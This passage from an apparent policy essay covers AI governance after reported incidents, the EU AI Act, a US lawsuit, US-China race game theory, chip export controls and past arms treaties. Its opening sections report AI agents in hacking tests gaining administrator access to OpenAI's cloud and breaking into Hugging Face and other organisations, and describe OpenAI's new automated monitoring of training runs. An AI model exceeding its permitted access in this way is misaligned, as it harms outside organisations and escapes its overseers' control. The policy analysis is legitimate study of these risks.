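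The companies learned of these problems in different ways. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier hints that something was wrong, and that its agents had also gained administrator-level access to part of its own cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says the models were trying to complete tests of their hacking ability. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, and at that rate a company that ran a million such tests a year would break into about 21 organisations. A duty to report incidents would not have helped until Anthropic went looking for them.

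OpenAI did then slow down. On 7 August, it concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Fortune (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

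OpenAI also began monitoring more of its own work. Before the summer, it had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools. Automated monitors now watch all such training and testing for its more capable models, using roughly 20% as much computation as the models themselves. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

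This is some of the best evidence that a voluntary limit can set a company back. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that cared only about speed would not have accepted them. But OpenAI itself judged whether Astra had reached the threshold, chose what to pause and decided when to resume. Some Astra training continued in more secure environments. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An old policy may well need revision, but a limit is weak if the company it restrains can rewrite it just as it starts to apply.

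The threshold also had little to do with the attack. Astra took no part in the Hugging Face break-in, according to OpenAI. Axios reports that the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, and that the research model was mainly responsible. A policy that applies only once a model reaches a certain level of ability will miss harm from a less capable model in a badly secured test.

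Anthropic temporarily halted training too, according to the OECD summary. It had dropped its 2023 pause commitment five months earlier, so the halt looks more like a new decision than the result of a fixed limit. It was probably a good decision, but nobody outside the company could have used the 2023 commitment to insist on it.

### What the EU can punish

The EU's AI Act is the main binding law on AI now in force. It took effect on 1 August 2024, though the European Commission explains that its provisions apply in stages. The bans came first, in February 2025. They cover practices such as:

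- manipulating people, or exploiting their age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm;
- "social scoring", which means treating people badly because of unrelated or disproportionate judgments about their behaviour;
- predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras;
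- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons.

A company that breaks one of these bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The bans cover only particular uses, so a developer could comply with all of them and still train the most dangerous model it can build.

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are more relevant to this debate. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm Houthoff. If a model poses systemic risks under the Act, its developer must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

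These duties carried no penalty for the first year. The Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines only since 2 August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask for access to it. The largest fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. The unit that uses these powers had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web.

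The Act does not require approval before a company trains or releases a general-purpose model. But a company that ignores its duties under the Act can lose access to the European market, a penalty that no company's own policy can impose.

### Does the Act apply inside a laboratory?

In October the Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the break-ins, which Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described as a first test of the rules. The office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The power to request more is one clear advantage of a law over a promise, since a company that reports voluntarily also decides what to leave out.

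On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or delay the decision until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

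The Commission may have trouble showing that the Act applies. The Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on an AI model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the break-ins, which happened during tests.

Apollo Research reads the exemption as covering experiments, training and other work before deployment, but not models that a company already uses internally. How it applies to general-purpose models remains partly uncertain. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it. This matters in the OpenAI case because an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack.

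The Commission could also argue, as Bloomberg's sources suggested, that the incidents count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and if OpenAI had already put Sol on the market, it is harder to describe the incidents as work on an unreleased model. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase normally describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan to test its agents on Hugging Face.

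On a plain reading, the companies seem to have the better case for the internal model and a weaker one for Sol. If a ruling went in their favour, the Act would not cover a company's own experiments, which is the same gap left by a law that regulates only use. The European Parliament and the member states could close the gap by amending the Act, though that would probably take years.

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report it, but may not require a company to report the next one. A developer with good legal advice might therefore choose not to report an attack.

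### How large a fine has to be

If the law does apply, the expected fine has to exceed the company's gain to deter a breach. For a provider with a turnover of €50 billion, a maximum fine of 3% of turnover is €1.5 billion. If the company sees a 50% chance of paying that much, the expected fine is €0.75 billion.

A company might gain by releasing a model before completing the required risk assessment. If the model raises the company's annual revenue of €50 billion by 10%, and 60% of the extra revenue is profit, each month of early release is worth €0.25 billion (€50 billion ÷ 12 × 0.1 × 0.6). The table compares that gain with the expected fine.

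| Chance of the largest fine | Expected fine | Early release that earns as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €0.15 billion | 18 days |
| 50% | €0.75 billion | 3 months |
| 90% | €1.35 billion | 5.4 months |

With a 50% chance of the largest fine, the company would gain by breaking the rule if that let it release the model more than three months early. Few risk assessments take that long, so the fine might deter a company from skipping one. It would be much less effective against a company that wanted to avoid a long halt. The fine would also be too small if the model were very successful. If revenue rose by 50% instead of 10%, releasing the model 18 days early would cover the expected fine.

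These figures overstate the law's deterrent effect in some respects. The Commission will seldom impose the largest fine, and it must consider the seriousness and duration of a breach. The chance of any fine depends partly on whether a few dozen officials can build a case against companies with far more lawyers. In a close race, a lead of a few weeks may also be worth more than the immediate revenue, because it attracts customers and staff who then stay.

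In another respect, the figures understate the law's strength. The maximum fine is a percentage of total turnover, so it grows with the business, unlike SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation. It is also high for companies that sell many other things, because revenue from those products counts too. A conglomerate with a turnover of €400 billion and an AI business no larger than the one in the example would risk a fine of €12 billion for the same breach.

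Taking a product off the market is a stronger threat than any of these fines. The EU's largest fine, three per cent of a year's turnover, equals about 11 days of a company's sales. In June the American government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and a company that lost all its sales for that long would lose more revenue than the fine would take. If a company made a fifth of its sales in the EU and had to withdraw everything there, its lost revenue would exceed the fine after about 55 days. It would lose less profit than revenue, because it would spend less on running its models, but it would also lose customers to its rivals. Unlike a fine, the loss keeps growing until the company complies.

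Another weakness of fines is that shareholders pay them. An executive who gains personally from winning the AI race may accept a risk to the company that he would not accept for himself. The prison terms in the Sanders–Casar bill address this problem.

### What a court could order

Courts can act without waiting for a regulator. On 12 November 2026, the American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued in San Francisco, asking the court to block OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from further developing the most advanced AI models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

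Under California's unfair competition law, a judge can order a company to stop an unlawful, unfair or misleading practice and to return money it wrongly took. Private plaintiffs cannot get damages, but the nonprofits want to stop the companies more than they want compensation. A judge can also issue a temporary order while the case continues, if the plaintiffs seem likely enough to win and the harm from waiting outweighs the harm the order would do to the companies.

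Private plaintiffs must show that the practice cost them money or property, which is hard when the harm they mainly fear is in the future. Courts sometimes decline such cases because they would have to settle complicated policy questions that a legislature or an agency is better able to decide. An order must also be clear enough that companies know what it forbids, and "the most advanced AI models" is no easier to define in a judgment than in a statute. Courts therefore seem unlikely to order a complete halt.

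The leaders' warnings show that the defendants foresaw a danger, but warning of a danger and arguing that careful companies should be the ones to face it is not an admission of an unfair practice. The break-ins are stronger evidence because they harmed organisations and resulted from specific security failures. The abandoned promises might also help if the plaintiffs could show that the companies misled people about how they would behave, though Anthropic and Meta could reply that they published every change.

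A narrower order is easier to imagine. A judge could forbid a company to run hacking tests until an outside expert confirmed that the agents could not reach the internet, or require the company to follow its published safety policy until it gave notice of a change. Either order would be much clearer than a ban on advanced AI, and a company that disobeyed it would be in contempt of court.

The suit may bring out information even if it fails. If it survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. A judge might keep the most sensitive material secret, but the company could not simply withhold it from the court the way Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence from the public.

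Even a complete victory would bind only five defendants. Their competitors could keep training larger models and hire the engineers the order had left idle. A legislature could at least impose the same rule on every company in its market.

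## Whether rival states would hold back

A national law cannot bind companies abroad, so if the United States made its AI companies slow down, Chinese companies could keep going and take the lead. President Trump raised this objection within days of Amodei's September essay, posting that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump and described two ways to win. A country can reach superintelligence first, or it can supply the open-weight models (those anyone can download and modify) that the rest of the world builds on. Leavy thinks Amodei's plan threatens America's chances at both, and that China is already ahead in the second. Users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months.

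The objection that rival states would not hold back is strong if AI is mainly an advantage to the country that develops it first. If AI might also escape its makers' control, both countries could lose, and the best choice for each depends on what it expects the other to do.

### A race between two states

A simple game shows how the danger and the prize pull against each other. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, under these rules:

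- If either state races, a catastrophe happens with probability *p* and costs each state *L*, wherever it starts.
- If there is no catastrophe, a state that raced alone gains *W* and the state left behind loses *S*.
- If both raced, each has an equal chance of gaining *W* or losing *S*.
- If neither races, each gets a modest benefit *B*.

Suppose the other state holds back. Racing is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pL* on average, and holding back is worth *B*. Holding back is at least as good when

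*p* ≥ (*W* − *B*) / (*W* + *L*).

If *W* and *S* are 100, *B* is 20 and *L* is 1,000, the threshold is 80/1,100, or about 7%. The next table gives the average results when *p* is 10%.

| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 20 each | A: −190, B: −10 |
| State A races | A: −10, B: −190 | −100 each |

If B holds back, A does better by holding back too (20 against −10). If B races, A does better by racing (−100 against −190), because the danger exists anyway and holding back would only give up A's chance of winning. Both states prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each will race if it expects the other to.

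At a 5% risk, a lone racer gets 45, which beats the 20 from mutual restraint, so each state races whatever the other does and both end up with −50. The main median estimates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were 5% and 10%. With these payoffs, two self-interested states could therefore keep an agreement at some risk levels within the ordinary range of expert disagreement but not at others. Each government's own estimate also matters. If one leader puts the risk at 15% and the other at 3%, the second will race.

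Even above the threshold, each state needs some confidence in the other:

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Confidence a state needs that the other will hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level is enough |
| 10% | 75% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 50% | 10% |

Even imperfect verification reduces how confident each state must be that the other will hold back. Suppose each state has a chance *v* of discovering the other's secret project early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms. At a 10% risk, the required confidence falls from 75% to 75% × (1 − *v*). Inspectors who would catch half of all secret projects in time would therefore lower it to about 38%.

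In the game, two racers are no more dangerous than one. But if competition makes companies skip precautions, a second racer adds to the danger, and a state may do better to hold back even if its rival races. If one racer creates a 10% risk of catastrophe, holding back is better once a second would raise the total above 19%. A government that believed its own entry would nearly double the risk should therefore stay out whatever its rival did. Few governments are likely to believe this about themselves. Each is more likely to think that it would be the careful one, and a state that puts the risk from its own project at only 5% will want to race even if its rival has stopped.

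### How far ahead the United States is

How much the United States could slow down on its own depends on its lead. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This is close to MIRI's 2025 estimate of about six months. *Red Lines*, a 2026 report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, puts the lag at three to 12 months, according to the Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026).

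Estimates of the lag differ partly because of how it is measured. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that scores jump when companies release new models, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as any American one. Suppose a Chinese model scores 150 in July, and American models scored 148 the previous December and 153 in February. Counting from the December model gives a lag of seven months, which is too long because the Chinese model is better, while counting from the February model gives five months, which is too short. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's results and compare the lines.

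The gap looks almost trivial on other measures. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's 2026 AI Index had found a 2.7% performance gap between the two countries' best models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October and called that the lowest on record, although the Stanford figure six months earlier was lower. For a government deciding whether it can risk a pause, the lag in months is more useful than the percentage difference in scores because it measures how long the second country took to reach the same level.

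Models with similar general scores can also differ widely in the abilities that worry governments most. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it soon ranked third in the world for model intelligence, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The same month, the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined its ability to carry out cyberattacks. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. One benchmark, described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), tests whether a model can build a complete working attack when given a known software flaw.

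It is unclear whether China's lag is growing. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of those open models are Chinese, so China's lag this year may be shorter than its long-run average. But in late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months, which it linked partly to export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

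A seven-month lead would survive a short delay but not a long one. If every American company copied Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next main training run, the country would lose about a fifth of its lead. If Amodei's proposed wait delayed each model by 30 days and companies finished three models a year, the country would lose three months a year and use up its lead in a little over two years. If American progress ran at half speed while China's continued unchanged, the lead would last 14 months. A complete halt would use it up in seven. Amodei thinks researchers need an extra year or two, which is longer than the entire lead. The race objection is therefore a weak argument against his company's present steps but a strong one against a long American halt with no agreement.

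These calculations assume that Chinese companies would go just as fast if the Americans slowed down, which may be wrong. A joint report from committees of the House of Representatives, published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, Chinese developers could catch up quickly but would find it harder to go further, because they would have no better American model to learn from. The committees want tougher policies towards Chinese AI, so they have some reason to play down Chinese ability, but the mechanism is plausible. An American slowdown would then reduce the American lead by less than these calculations suggest, especially if companies also kept their newest models from the public.

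### Chips and export controls

China has far fewer advanced chips than its companies would like, but Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that the country had the equivalent of around two million H100s by the end of 2025. That was enough to train about seven leading models of early 2026 at once, each in a hundred days, if one organisation could have devoted every chip in the country to the task. The shortage slows research and leaves less capacity for customers, but a determined government could still carry out a frontier training run.

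The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Chinese buyers had ordered few because they were trying to build their own supply, which Bessent thought was probably many years behind.

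Until recently the controls let a Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia chip rent time on one in another country (TechSpot, *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. It restricts exports to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under American arms embargoes, which include China, Iran and Russia (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). Data centres and exporters must investigate who owns or controls their customers (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Sellers will also need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on.

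The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company based in Singapore, shows why officials were worried. The company reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have ended up in China. The Commerce and Justice Departments began investigating it in 2024, about two years before the government issued the rule.

Nobody can say exactly how much the controls have slowed China. Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries begins in 2023, after the controls did, so it has no baseline from before them. China has been behind throughout, as supporters of the controls would expect, but it has stayed within about a year despite having much less computing power. The controls have probably helped to preserve a lead of months, but they have not widened it to years.

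American controls on AI chips both help and hinder a joint limit. A rule that makes data centres identify their customers creates some of the records that verification would need. But the harder it is for China to buy American chips, the more reason it has to build a supply chain that foreign inspectors cannot see into. Governments can use the bottleneck in chipmaking to enforce an agreement only while the bottleneck lasts.

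### China's position

Beijing reacted angrily to Amodei's plan, which combined a slowdown among democracies with tighter chip controls on China. The commerce ministry called his essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Stan notes that the ministry treated a company executive's personal essay as though it were White House policy.

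The state-run Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers on the plan. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, called it hostile. He pointed out that Amodei asks Washington to hold China back and widen the American lead, yet accepts that pacing AI will eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure".

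Xiang's objection is a good one. Slowing down only while ahead makes sense from an American point of view, but it would require China to accept permanent second place in exchange for safety. A Chinese leader who shared all of Amodei's fears about AI could still refuse those terms. China might accept more equal ones, such as the same cap for both countries.

President Xi Jinping has sounded more willing to cooperate. According to China's account of their talks in Washington in September, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and jointly prevent its misuse. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he again called for the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump said there that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump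 Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

China also has domestic rules it could build on. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must follow content rules. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm, which is close to requiring approval before release. But the measures mostly govern what a chatbot may say, and they do not cover AI that a company develops without offering it to the public. They show that Beijing can restrain its own companies, but they are not evidence that it wants to restrain the training of more capable models.

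Xi gave up little by making his statements, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader. The game above gives the same result when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win nine races out of ten instead of five, with the risk of catastrophe still at 10%. The leader must then be 84% confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself, because racing has become less bad for it. The state that is behind needs to be only 38% confident. Chip controls that widen the American lead may therefore make China more willing to accept a mutual limit and the United States less willing to offer one. The positions the two presidents took in Shenzhen fit this pattern, but they would also fit a simpler explanation, that neither is very worried about catastrophe.

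### Talks since September

On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two governments alert each other to AI incidents. The proposal excluded chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week, Trump and Xi agreed to create the alert channel and hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

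Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to use the channel or what each side would tell the other. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they didn't cross any agreed threshold for using it, and a government might prefer to keep a similar accident secret.

The US and Chinese governments use different words for AI. The White House said they had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls it AI throughout. The difference matters little for an incident channel, but it would be a real problem for a treaty that banned superintelligence, because one party now officially uses that term for all AI, including chatbots.

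In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reports the speech, adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The new chip rule came six days after the speech, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

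The Shenzhen meeting produced one agreement about how states use AI. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use it. The scope is unclear because he first said "any military decisions" and then "major military actions", which would leave smaller ones to machines. He described no way to check compliance, and it is very hard for outsiders to verify who approves a strike. He also said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

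None of these steps limits what either country may train. They could still be useful, because officials who exchange testing methods learn how the other side thinks about the risk, and the game suggests that each government's belief about the other matters almost as much as the danger itself. So far, the agreements have not required either side to give up any advantage in the race, so they are weak evidence that either would accept one that did. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

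### Whether restraint serves each state's own interest

The researchers Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. A government would race because it expected superintelligence to give the winner overwhelming power. But a system that powerful would also be hard to control, and rivals who expected to lose everything would have good reason to attack before it was finished. On this view, the two countries face a problem of trust, as in the game at 10%, and both would be better off with an agreement they could verify.

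The main weakness of this argument is that a bigger prize also makes cheating more tempting. Raising the value of winning the race from 100 to 1,000, which equals the loss from the catastrophe, would raise the threshold in the game from 7% to 49%. If a lone racer also had a 30% chance of provoking a war and losing another 1,000, the threshold would fall only to 34%. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, it should probably count for far more than any national victory. With the prize at 1,000 and the catastrophe at 10,000, the threshold falls to about 9%, even without the risk of war.

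Self-interest gives a government a strong reason to hold back if it sees about a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. The reason is much weaker if the government expects, at worst, a serious accident from which its country would recover. This difference may explain why people who agree about the strategic importance of AI disagree so sharply about the race. Evidence about loss of control could therefore do more than diplomacy to help secure an agreement, provided that both rival governments find it convincing.

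### Preventive war and deterrence

A state that fears losing the race could also attack the leader before the race is over. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine how the United States could make such an attack less likely. They focus on the fear that the leader will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way by every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will provide one, because the winner would also have to protect itself against nuclear retaliation. But rivals might act on the fear even if it were mistaken.

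The danger could arise even if only private companies were racing. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers' views of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Since then, the Pentagon has given leading AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million, which makes that view easier to hold.

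A rival considering war would be uncertain whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States would gain one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy the rival's state. If Chinese leaders put these chances at 50%, 50% and 40%, the combined chance would be 10%. If a war would harm China half as much as the destruction of its state, attacking would make sense only if that chance was above 50%, even if the attack was sure to succeed. On these invented figures, a preventive war would be a very bad choice. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is, and Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

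Sabotage would usually harm the attacker less than war, so a state could justify it with less certainty about the threat. If the consequences of a cyberattack on a data centre were only a twentieth as bad for the attacker as losing its state, a 10% chance of that loss would be enough to justify the attack. In 2025, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a theory of deterrence in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals could and would sabotage it. This would restrain states without a treaty, but the restraint would be unstable. Nobody has agreed on what counts as a bid for dominance, a small or well-hidden project may escape attack, and the victim of a supposedly limited strike might see it as the start of a larger war.

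The leading state could instead try to reassure its rivals. Patell and Guest use "restraint" for a promise not to threaten other countries' survival even after acquiring AI that would make it easy. Such a promise is hard to make believable. A president could make it publicly, so that breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but the gain from breaking it might far outweigh the damage. American voters also might not punish a leader for deceiving a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest also warn that intentions change, because officials leave office and new power may change the people who hold it.

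They therefore consider ways to make the threatening use difficult or impossible, such as limits on who in government may use the most powerful systems and hardware that prevents an AI system from having certain capabilities. Some of their ideas depend on technology that does not exist. They are more optimistic if rivals are only uncertain about American intentions, because modest reassurance might then be enough. In the example above, if Chinese leaders came to think there was only a 10% chance that the United States would use its advantage to threaten their survival, the combined threat would fall from 10% to 2.5%, below the level that justified sabotage.

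An agreement not to build such AI would avoid much of this problem, because inspectors can check whether a country has a forbidden data centre today, but not what a future president would do with an overwhelming advantage.

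## What earlier bans on dangerous technology achieved

Governments have agreed before to give up weapons and chemicals they feared. Some have complied for decades, but the Soviet Union began violating one agreement almost as soon as it had signed. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, call an agreement successful if it restrains what states do, even if some of them cheat or the restraint is temporary. Some agreements have succeeded by that standard, but they are exceptions, since states mostly compete in military technology without agreed limits.

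### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the closest parallel to a cap on computation, because it set numerical limits on a technology. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy wanted to avoid an expensive race to build battleships and battlecruisers. They agreed that no new ship of either type would displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. They also fixed the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets in the ratio 5:5:3.

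The most successful arms limits between the world wars covered only capital ships, and nobody inspected the shipyards. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this narrow scope to spies' ability to check on capital ships reliably. Broader limits would have needed inspectors. France demanded inspections because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany was staying weak, and Britain resisted them because they might expose weaknesses in its own forces.

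The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the race in battleships. The signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of them and built very few new ones for over a decade. But the treaty limited only the size of each cruiser, to 10,000 tons, and not the number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. A second treaty capped cruisers in 1930, though France and Italy did not accept those limits. Some ships also exceeded the size limit, for which the treaty contained no penalty. In 1936 the Italian cruiser Gorizia put into Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that it was well over 10,000 tons.

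Japan resented its smaller share of warship tonnage under the Washington Naval Treaty. It gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan then built the battleship Yamato, which was nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that several signatories had broken the treaty in spirit or outright before Japan left.

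Fourteen years without a battleship race was still a considerable achievement. An AI treaty could run into the same two problems. If it capped only training, developers would put their money into models that compute longer when answering. And a country that felt the cap had locked it into second place might leave as soon as it thought it could catch up.

### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has 189 parties but no system for checking whether they comply. Instead, it has consultations between governments, annual reports that members write about themselves, and a support office with three full-time staff (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

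The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Wasil and colleagues write that its main agency, Biopreparat, employed more than 50,000 people, though other estimates are 30,000 to 40,000. The programme stockpiled anthrax and smallpox and prepared some agents for use in intercontinental missiles. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site.

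Western governments learned how large the programme was from two of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, who defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, then admitted the violation.

The Soviet Biopreparat programme is discouraging evidence for anyone who hopes that whistleblowers will expose secret AI projects. It had as many as 30,000 employees, yet about 15 years passed before one of them revealed it, which is one disclosure in up to 450,000 person-years of work. Most employees probably didn't know what their work was for. But even if only one in a hundred knew, that is one disclosure in 4,500 person-years, and at that rate a secret AI project of 200 people would have about a 4% chance of exposure each year. Whistleblowers would expose a project sooner in an open society, and MIRI's offer of asylum might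 help, but the Soviet case suggests that a determined police state can keep a very large programme secret.

Members of the convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report that it objected that inspectors might learn companies' secrets, and that a country breaking the ban could still hide its work at sites it did not have to declare. The same inspection scheme can have both problems, and AI companies and defence ministries would probably raise both objections to inspections of data centres.

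The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has inspectors. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of another, and the accused state cannot refuse. The inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote to stop it. This power is stronger than the one in MIRI's draft, which would let the United States or China block a short-notice inspection of its own sites. Yet it did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons. Russia protected Syria with its veto in the UN Security Council, and the convention's members did little more than suspend Syria's rights in 2021.

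### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is part of the reason. Under the treaty, the five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons, and every other country that joined promised not to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons.

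India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Of the roughly 190 countries that did join, only North Korea went on to build its first bomb afterward, which is an impressive record. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and nine have them today. But the difference doesn't measure what the treaty achieved, because his number was a warning, bombs are expensive, and countries such as West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection instead.

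Inspectors did their job in North Korea, finding in 1992 that the country's plutonium did not match its declarations. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended its withdrawal before it took effect, left in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. Other governments imposed sanctions, but these did not make the regime give up a weapon it thought it needed to survive.

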